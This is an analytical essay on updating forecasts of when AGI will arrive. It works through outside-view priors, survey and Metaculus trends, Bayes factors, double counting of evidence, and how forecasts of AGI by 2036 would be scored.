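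The median moved about 18 years in two and a half years, but the probability for 2042 rose only from about 29% to 50%. A rational forecaster at 29% could have up to a 58% chance of later reaching 50%. The squares of the two changes in probability add up to about 0.02, compared with an initial uncertainty, p(1 − p), of about 0.21. The shift in dates looks large because respondents spread their probability over many decades, so each year corresponds to only one or two percentage points.

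The pool of people surveyed also changed. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated nearly all the 2016 questions and again invited authors from two large conferences, so those two surveys are the easiest to compare. Their medians differ by only a year or two. The 13-year drop came in the 2023 survey, when AI Impacts went from two publication venues to six (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). Some of that drop could reflect who answered, although the further five-year drop in 2024 came with the same six venues.

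The published median is also a statistical construction. According to thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, AI Impacts fitted smooth distributions to the answers of 1,714 people in 2023 and combined them. Conservation of expected evidence applies to each person's beliefs, but it needn't hold for the combined forecast when the people surveyed differ each time, even if they all update perfectly.

The inconsistency between the two questions within one survey is much larger than any change over time. In 2024, the date for every task was 2042, while the date for every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation they still couldn't do. AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers differ so much, according to Portfolio. A forecaster who updates towards these surveys has to choose between the two dates, and that choice matters more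 than the trend. But both dates have moved earlier in every survey since 2022, so the direction doesn't depend on the wording.

The 2024 survey drew 2,052 replies from 19,874 invitations, and AI Impacts kept 1,580 of those replies. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate nearly all the results of 2025 and 2026. If the respondents were updating rationally, the next median could still be earlier or later than 2042.

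### Metaculus

Metaculus forecasts have moved in both directions. According to ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026), forecast AGI dates became much earlier when OpenAI released its reasoning models o1 and o3 in late 2024 and early 2025, but the Metaculus date for "strong AGI" then moved later, to about November 2033. By July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed October 2032. ABC Money is a secondary source, so the exact size of the intermediate moves is uncertain.

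Time alone could have produced much of the median's move to a later date, so the move doesn't necessarily mean that the excitement over reasoning models had been excessive, though it may have been. A crowd that gave AGI the same chance of arriving every year would have moved its median about 14 months later between January 2025 and March 2026 without learning anything discouraging. The crowd would have needed some good news about AI progress to keep its median where it was.

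The move from November 2033 to October 2032 is more informative because it goes against this drift. Four months without AGI should have pushed the date later, but it moved 13 months earlier. The users must have become more optimistic about AI progress, unless different people were answering.

Over the longer period, the change is again smaller than the dates suggest. In October 2022, the users gave a 29% chance by 2030 and 50% by 2039, which puts the chance by late 2033 at about 38%. By early 2026, they had raised that chance to 50%. A rational forecaster could have had up to a 76% chance of making that move, so it isn't evidence that the users were unreasonable in 2022. It also doesn't show that they updated fast enough, since the rule would have allowed them to stay at 38%.

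## A complete update worked through in numbers

A forecaster can now combine the steps to calculate the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the end of 2026. All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes 2026 ends without AGI.

| Illustrative input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, counting from 1956 | 1/300 | Davidson's central value |
| First-trial probability, counting from 2012 | 1/20 | Assumed; Davidson found anything above 1/50 hard to justify |
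| Initial weights on the two counts | 80% and 20% | Assumed |
| Bayes factor for progress | 10 | Assumed |
| Weight reserved for an unspecified model | 20% | Assumed |

### Route A: the 1956 prior and a factor for progress

The 1956 count gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036, which is odds of 10 to 369. Multiplying by 10 gives odds of 100 to 369, which is a 100/469, or 21%, chance.

The prior uses no information about what AI systems can do, so the factor of 10 has to cover the whole state of AI at the end of 2026, including what systems could already do in 2020 and what they still can't do. The factor should also already include a discount for selection. For comparison, Christiano gave a factor of two to an olympiad gold, and three independent results of that strength would give a factor of only eight.

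To check that a factor of 10 is reasonable, the forecaster can write down how likely this much progress was for each range of AGI dates:

| AGI arrives | Prior | Chance of this much progress by 2026 | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2036 | 2.6% | 50% | 21% |
| 2037–2056 | 4.9% | 30% | 24% |
| Later or never | 92.5% | 3.7% | 55% |

Multiplying the two middle columns and adding up the rows gives 6.2%, the overall chance of this much progress. Each row's share of that total is its updated probability. The chance of this much progress was 50% in the first row and 5% in the last two rows taken together, so the factor is 10.

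These numbers also commit the forecaster to a 45% chance of AGI by 2056. If that seems too high, at least one of the three likelihoods must change. Someone might object that AI in 2026 would look just as impressive if AGI were coming in the 2040s. Raising the 30% likelihood to 50% to reflect this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to 18% and raises the chance by 2056 to 52%.

### Route B: some weight on a new start in 2012

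Suppose the forecaster instead gives 20% weight to the idea that deep learning began a new regime in 2012, with a first-trial probability of 1/20. The other 80% stays on the count that starts in 1956.

The first step is to update these weights on the lack of AGI. The chance of reaching the end of 2026 without AGI was 299/369 (81%) on the 1956 count and 19/33 (58%) on the 2012 count.

1956 count: 0.80 × 0.810 = 0.648

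2012 count: 0.20 × 0.576 = 0.115

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.763, gives weights of 85% and 15%. The 2012 count gives a 10/43, or 23%, chance of AGI by 2036. The weighted average is

0.849 × 2.64% + 0.151 × 23.3% = 5.7%

About 3.5 of those 5.7 percentage points come from the 2012 count, even though it has only 15% of the weight.

This calculation treats 80% and 20% as the weights before any failures. If they were instead the forecaster's weights in 2012, the 1956 count should be tested only on the years since 2012. Under that count, the chance of no AGI in those years was 96%. The weights then become 87% and 13%, and the forecast falls slightly, to 5.3%.

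Davidson warns against giving a rule a low initial weight because it predicted AGI too early. A forecaster who chose 20% for that reason, and then lowered it to 15%, would count the lack of AGI twice.

### Route C: counting the same progress twice

Route B has no explicit factor for progress, so adding one may seem natural. Multiplying odds of 0.061 by 10 gives odds of 0.61, or a 38% chance of AGI by 2036.

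Whether this is correct depends on where the 1/20 came from. Suppose the forecaster would have used 1/300 for the 2012 count too, but raised it to 1/20 after seeing what language models could do. With 1/300 on both counts, the forecast is 2.7%. Raising the 2012 value to 1/20 brings the forecast to 5.7%, which multiplies the odds by 2.16. The forecaster has already applied that factor for progress, so multiplying by 10 brings the total to nearly 22.

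If they think progress justifies a factor of 10 in total, they have only a factor of 10/2.16, or 4.6, left to apply. That gives 22%, almost the same as route A. The other 16 percentage points in route C come from double counting.

| Route | Total factor for progress, if progress is the reason for the 1/20 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1956 count, then a factor of 10 | 10 | 21% |
| B: both counts, no further factor | 2.2 | 5.7% |
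| C: both counts, then a factor of 10 | 22 | 38% |
| C with the overlap removed | 10 | 22% |

This mistake is easy to make because people usually choose their priors after seeing the data. *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015) quotes the statistician Jim Berger, who says that experts have typically seen the data by the time anyone asks for their prior, and raises the question of how such a prior can contain information separate from those data.

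The essay *good if make prior after data instead of before* defends choosing a prior after seeing the data, using the example of aliens. Someone might begin with two hypotheses, that there are aliens and that there aren't, and give each 50%. When they see the evidence, they realise it also matters whether people tend to hallucinate such things. They can then split the 50% for "no aliens" into 41% for a world where people don't and 9% for one where they do.

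A forecaster may have an equally good reason to add a 2012 start to their list after seeing language models. But they should give it the weight and first-trial probability they would have chosen without seeing those models. To test this, they can imagine that AI had made no progress since 2012. If they would not use 1/20 in that case, the number already includes some of the progress.

If they would still use 1/20, because it comes from a reference class, route C is valid and 38% is the right answer. Even then, they could make the mistake of keeping the old weights. Applying the factor of 10 to each count separately gives 21% and 75%, and averaging these with the old weights of 85% and 15% gives 29%. But the progress is also evidence about which count is right. AGI by 2036 was much more likely under the 2012 count, so that count's weight should rise from 15% to 31%, which brings the average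 to 38%.

### Other priors and other factors

The table uses unrounded priors. The 15% in the last row is what route B would give if the forecaster had initially put 68% on the 2012 count instead of 20%.

| Prior for AGI by 2036 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 7.5% | 21% | 45% |
| 5.7% | 15% | 38% | 65% |
| 15% | 35% | 64% | 84% |

Going from the top row to the bottom multiplies the odds by 6.5, and going from the left column to the right multiplies them by 10. So within these ranges, the factor for progress matters somewhat more than the prior.

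The last two rows are valid only if AI's recent progress did not influence the prior, which is doubtful for someone who assigns 68% weight to a first-trial probability of 1/20.

With the 2.6% prior, the factor of 30 in the right-hand column is also larger than the factor of 20 for evidence that only rules out dates after 2056.

### Reserving 20% for an unspecified model

All these results assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) distinguishes three ways a risk estimate can fail: the theory, the model or the calculation may be wrong. Here, the model treats years as independent trials with the same chance of success, and it is more likely to be wrong than the arithmetic.

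Suppose the forecaster finishes route A and then gives 20% weight to "something else". The result depends on the probability of AGI by 2036 under "something else". If that probability is 20%, the forecast is 0.8 × 21.3% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 21%, which is almost the same as before. Across all possible values, from 0% to 100%, the forecast ranges from 17% to 37%.

The result can change more if the forecaster set the 20% aside *before* considering AI's progress. The reserve's weight then depends on how likely that progress was under "something else". Under Route A, the progress had a 6.2% chance overall. If the forecaster had given it a 20% chance under "something else", the reserve would grow from 20% to 45%.

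| Chance of AGI by 2036 under "something else", after the progress | 20% reserve added at the end | 20% reserve set beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18% | 14% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% |
| 50% | 27% | 34% |

The second method is more consistent, but a forecaster who didn't write down the 20% chance of progress beforehand should probably use the first.

A reserve matters most when the calculated probability is low. If "something else" gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036, reserving 20% of the weight for it raises the original 2.6% to 6.1%, and about two-thirds of the new figure comes from the reserve. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar point about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The calculated risk of a disaster was tiny, but the chance of an error in the safety assessment might be something like 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. A forecaster who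 reports 2.6% should therefore worry more about errors in the model than about the precision of the figure.

### What a sceptic and a believer disagree about

Changing one of route A's inputs at a time shows which disagreements matter.

| Input changed | AGI by 2036 | Underlying disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | |
| Factor for progress is 3 or 30 | 7.5% or 45% | Whether AI could be this good in 2026 with AGI still far off |
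| First-trial probability is 1/1,000 or 1/100 | 9% or 37% | How long research goals as ambitious as AGI usually take |
| Count starts in 2012 | 24% | Whether failures before deep learning are relevant |
| Half a virtual success instead of one | 18% | How much decades of failure should lower expectations |

People often argue about whether the early decades of AI research should count, but here this moves the forecast by only three percentage points.

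Suppose a sceptic uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000 and a factor of 3, while a believer in short timelines uses 1/100 and a factor of 30.

| | Factor of 3 | Factor of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/1,000 | 2.7% (sceptic) | 22% |
| First-trial probability of 1/100 | 15% | 64% (believer) |

If the believer persuaded the sceptic only about the reference classes, the sceptic would move from 2.7% to 15%. Persuading the sceptic only about recent progress would move them to 22%. Neither argument alone would bring them close to 64%.

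The sceptic and the believer disagree about progress because they differ on how likely we were to see AI this good if AGI *won't* arrive by 2036. Suppose both think the chance was 50% if AGI will arrive by then. The sceptic's factor of 3 then implies a chance of about 17% if it won't, and the believer's factor of 30 implies about 1.7%. The sceptic might defend the 17% by arguing that the tests were easier than they looked, that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do in real work, or that many stages remain before AGI.

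The believer's 1.7% needs stronger evidence. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, evidence that only ruled out dates after 2056 would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to 37%, a factor of about 10. To reach 64%, the believer also has to show that AGI is more likely in the next ten years than in the following twenty. A measured speed-up in AI research might show this, if the believer also knows how much research remains.

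## Whether the outside-view estimates of 2020 to 2022 were too low

A publisher signs a first-time novelist and gives him a 10% chance of finishing the book within three years, based on the record of other first-time novelists. Two years later she has read 300 good pages. Her 10% may have been a fair estimate from that record when she signed him, but it is far too low now. Still, nothing has refuted it, because he hasn't finished the book and has a year left.

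Someone who calls Davidson's 8% chance of AGI by 2036 too low could mean that it was a poor estimate in 2021, that nobody should hold it today, or that events have proved it wrong. These claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others.

### What people knew at the time

The main defence of the 8% is that it deliberately leaves out AI progress. Davidson excluded anything about the methods or achievements of AI research, estimates of how much computation AGI needs, comparisons between AI systems and brains, and the opinions of AI researchers. This ruled out even the remark that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2023 because the best systems were still some way off. Davidson told readers to rely less on the result the more they trusted the excluded arguments.

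As a starting point, 8% was high enough in 2021 to justify taking AGI by 2036 seriously. Davidson concluded that a figure below about 5% would mostly reflect a belief, held before any research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

One of the permitted inputs, the growth rate of the largest training run, turned out too low. Davidson's central assumption was about 1.9-fold a year, but the later estimate in Astral Codex Ten's review is 3.6-fold. If Davidson had known about the faster growth up to 2025 and kept the central assumption after that, the version that counts computing power would have had nearly a third more trials by 2036, and its probability of AGI by then would have been roughly 19% instead of 15%. Since that version started with 30% of the weight, the headline figure would have risen by only about one percentage point.

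The defence is weaker for the insights-based model. Its users have to judge the state of the field when they guess what fraction of the discoveries has already been made, so someone who arrived at 8% by 2050 can't say that they ignored AI's progress by design.

The prior looks different when compared with forecasts other people made in 2022 using all the evidence they had. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the 2022 tournament's timeline questions with its organisers, reports median forecasts of whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists.

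| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's prior | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI | 9% | 46% | 87% |

For 2030, Davidson's figure was higher than the superforecasters'. They could see that the systems of 2022 were far from AGI, but Davidson's rules excluded that evidence. For 2050 and 2100, his figures were much lower than everyone else's. Treated as a forecast, the prior was therefore already far from other forecasts in 2022, but only for the later dates.

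Even this depends on the wording. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The superforecasters' median was 13% and the experts' was 25%. On a straight line between published figures, Davidson's prior gives about 15% by 2070. So superforecasters who could use all the evidence landed close to the outside view when they had to imagine AI replacing workers, and far above it when they had to imagine Bostrom making a statement. (The comparison is rough. More superforecasters answered the later survey, and it offered no reward for accuracy.)

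People still argue about whether long timelines were reasonable before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky criticises Open Philanthropy for putting its reputation behind median timelines of more than 30 years. He thinks it should have said "I don't know" instead of publishing elaborate models with false premises.

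Others in the discussion defend Open Philanthropy on three grounds. Staff members recall that much of its AI safety funding targeted scenarios with shorter timelines than its reports suggested. Forecasters outside the organization were further off. Cotra's 2020 model had developers spending $1 billion on a training run in 2025, while superforecasters in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. Yudkowsky may also turn out to be wrong in the other direction, since in 2017 he made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030.

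Yudkowsky's point has some force against the outside-view numbers in particular. A forecaster who puts 80% on AGI arriving after 2100 or never is making a confident claim about this century, not admitting ignorance. Davidson avoids that criticism only by presenting the figure as a prior.

### Readers who used the prior as a forecast

One team in the 2022 tournament listed Davidson's probabilities of AGI (8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100) alongside expert surveys and the biological anchors model, as "very thoughtful numbers" about when AGI would arrive. A forecaster who averages these mixes estimates that don't account for GPT-3 with estimates that do. Averaging also pulls the result towards Davidson's prior, whereas an update would start from that prior and move away from it.

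Epoch AI's review did something similar on a larger scale. It gave Davidson's model 28% of the weight among explicit models, although Epoch AI warned that the weights did not necessarily reflect its staff's overall views. The effect on the average can be worked out from the published figures:

| Models included | AGI or transformative AI by 2050 |
|---|---|
| All five | 29% |
| All except Davidson's | 36% |
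| Only the two inside-view models | 46% |

The published average is 27%, and the small difference probably comes from rounding and from Epoch AI's fitted curves. Together, the three outside-view models lowered the average by 17 percentage points. Anyone who used the 27% as a forecast gave nearly half the weight to models that made little or no use of what AI systems could do.

A later report by Davidson uses other evidence, building on biological anchors, and its median date for AGI was 2043. An engineer who worked on it says in the 2025 discussion that its basic model existed by December 2021, nine months after the outside-view report came out. Davidson therefore can't have regarded the 8% as final, and the arguments for much earlier dates were available well before ChatGPT.

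### The 2026 expert panel

The best recent figures for comparison come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

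The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying 80% by 50% gives a 40% chance by 2050. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Davidson's 11% by 2050 is odds of 0.124, and 40% is odds of 0.667, so updating from 11% to 40% takes a Bayes factor of 5.4.

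That comparison makes the prior look better than it should, because Davidson's figures date from the end of 2020 and five years have since passed without AGI. Those years lower the headline chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, which implies that the model put a 3.6% chance on AGI arriving during them. Removing the same 3.6% from the other dates gives the second column below. For 2039 and 2065, the first column interpolates linearly between published figures.

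| AGI by | Davidson, end of 2020 | Davidson, start of 2026 | Expert panel, spring 2026 | Factor from the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 9% | 5% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 2050 | 11% | 8% | 40% | 8 |
| 2065 | 14% | 11% | 60% | 13 |
| 2100 | 20% | 17% | 80% | 19 |

The factor gets larger as the date gets later, so the biggest disagreement is about whether AGI will take centuries. If the panel differed from Davidson mainly because recent AI systems made AGI look close, we would expect the largest factor in the top row. Davidson's model has a very long tail. The panel gives that tail little probability, but is still not confident that AGI will arrive in the next decade.

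Even Davidson's high-end inputs gave only a 35% chance by 2100, less than the panel gives for 2050.

The differences between the definitions partly offset each other. The panel's AGI has to beat nine professionals in ten, and the panel has to notice and agree that it exists, while Davidson's only has to match a human. But the panel's AGI may cost five times as much as a person. Questions about what a panel will agree on have also caused problems before. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after readers found an error in how it had presented one from an earlier wave.

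Much of the factor of 5 or 8 covers evidence that was available in 2022 and that Davidson left out, so it doesn't measure AI progress since 2020. Experts in the 2022 tournament had already given a 45.5% chance by 2050, and that year's AI Impacts survey gave 40%. They were different people answering different questions, but 40% by 2050 was an ordinary expert opinion before GPT-4. Because the factor already covers such evidence, a forecaster who applies it shouldn't update on GPT-3 again.

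This panel's forecast is also late by current standards. Its median date is around 2058, allowing for the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI this century. Metaculus users, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed and the AI Futures Project all expect comparable milestones much earlier. Before the survey closed, METR's 80% time horizon had already nearly reached the level that the panel's experts expected for the end of 2026.

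The experts and superforecasters have been revising their forecasts slightly upwards. When the institute asked them again to rate how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 in the summer of 2025 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Nothing has refuted the prior, since later opinion isn't an outcome. If AGI takes three more centuries, the panel of 2026 will have been wrong and Davidson's long tail will have been right. But someone who still gives AGI an 8% chance by 2050 is claiming that seventy years of results in AI leave the odds where a person isolated since 1956 would put them. They need an argument for that claim. Pointing out that the panel might be wrong isn't enough, because the panel might also be wrong by expecting AGI too late.

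### Hassabis and the sceptics

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had previously said three to five years, and his growing confidence came partly from progress with agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

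Hassabis's earlier statements make this look less like an update. Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, quotes him in January 2025 saying "probably three to five years", which meant 2028 to 2030. Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü* reports that he said that summer there was perhaps a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years. At Davos in January 2026 he again said five to ten years, and a few months later he said 2030, give or take a year.

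The midpoint of his January 2025 range was January 2029, and the midpoint of his October 2026 range was April 2029. His estimate therefore moved by only three months over 21 months, although he gave dates in the 2030s in between. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) also notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, so one shouldn't read much into any single change.

Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing whether a system given only the knowledge available in 1911 can derive general relativity. (Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes the test with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905.) If he meant an even chance of such a system by 2030, his odds would be about 16 times Davidson's original odds for that year. But he rarely gives probabilities,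 and he has acknowledged using urgent language partly to make governments and economists pay attention. That is a reason to discount his dates, as with any filtered evidence.

The sceptics disagree with Hassabis's later, faster forecast much more than they agree with Davidson. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, contrasts that forecast with the slower one from the Davos interview, sides with the slower one, and says that AGI isn't close and won't come this decade. Davidson's prior also gave only a 6% chance of AGI by 2030. But Hassabis's Davos range was 2031 to 2036, which falls within Davidson's deadline. Marcus may have been endorsing Hassabis's reasons more than his dates, but someone can reject every forecast of AGI in the 2020s and still think Davidson's 8% by 2036 is much too low.

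Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes a different objection. He considers the current kind of large model a dead end, according to Demis Hassabis in the interview *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026). Hassabis disagrees, though he thinks AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, such as systems that keep learning from experience.

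If LeCun is right, progress in these models is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, and the outside-view prior regains much of its value. A forecaster who was sure of this might stay near 4.6% by 2036, but few people can be sure. Suppose someone thinks LeCun has a 50% chance of being right, and would give AGI by 2036 a 5% chance if he is and a 30% chance if he isn't. Their forecast is 17.5%, nearly four times the 4.6%. LeCun's view also concerns the method rather than the date. The boom has brought in researchers and computing power that could move to a better method, and Davidson's model counts those inputs as extra trials.

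### What would refute them

AGI by Davidson's definition hasn't arrived. That is consistent with the prior, but it is the only test so far and an easy one to pass. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores models on a scale of human cognitive abilities, put GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%, with severe weaknesses in storing long-term memories. These scores confirm that AGI had not arrived by 2025, but a rise of 30 points in under two and a half years gives little reason to think it is centuries away.

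A looser definition of AGI would change even this. At Davos, Kantrowitz told Hassabis that OpenAI's Sam Altman wished everyone could agree that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis disagreed and said AGI shouldn't become a marketing term. Anyone who wants to score the 8% forecast in 2036 should settle on a definition now.

One way to score a probability forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Scores are measured in *nats*, and the difference between two forecasters' scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. Suppose one forecaster gave AGI by 2036 an 8% chance and another gave it 50%.

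If AGI arrives: ln(0.50/0.08) = 1.83 nats in favour of the 50% forecast

If it doesn't: ln(0.92/0.50) = 0.61 nats in favour of the 8% forecast

AGI's arrival would favor the higher forecast by a Bayes factor of 6.25, and its absence would favor the lower one by a factor of 1.84. Someone who had trusted both forecasters equally would then put 86% of their trust in the higher one if AGI arrived, and 65% in the lower one if it didn't. Neither result would settle which forecaster to trust, but AGI's arrival would be three times as strong evidence, measured in nats, as its absence.

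Given the two scores, the 8% and 50% forecasts would do equally well on average if the chance of AGI by 2036 were 0.61/(0.61 + 1.83), or 25%. The 2026 expert panel gives only a 20% chance even by 2039, so anyone who shares its view should expect the 8% forecast to score better than the 50% forecast, even though they think 8% is too low.

The tournament's question about 2030 will give an earlier result. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts on AI gave 9%. If he does, the experts' log score will be better by 2.2 nats, because they gave that outcome 9 times the probability. If he doesn't, the superforecasters' score will be better by only 0.08 nats, a probability ratio of 1.09.

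The 9% could easily have been different, because only five people answered as AI experts. The median among the 12 to 15 experts of all kinds was 3%, which would score only 1.1 nats better than the superforecasters' forecast if AGI arrived. The question also depends on one philosopher's opinion, and he might recognize a system as AGI before it meets Davidson's definition, or years after.

If AGI has not arrived by 2030, that will do little to separate the 2022 forecasts, because AGI by then was unlikely under all of them. The outcome will separate the 2026 forecasts more. On a logarithmic score, someone who now gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 would do 0.63 nats worse than Davidson's original 6% if it doesn't arrive by then, and 2.1 nats better if it does.
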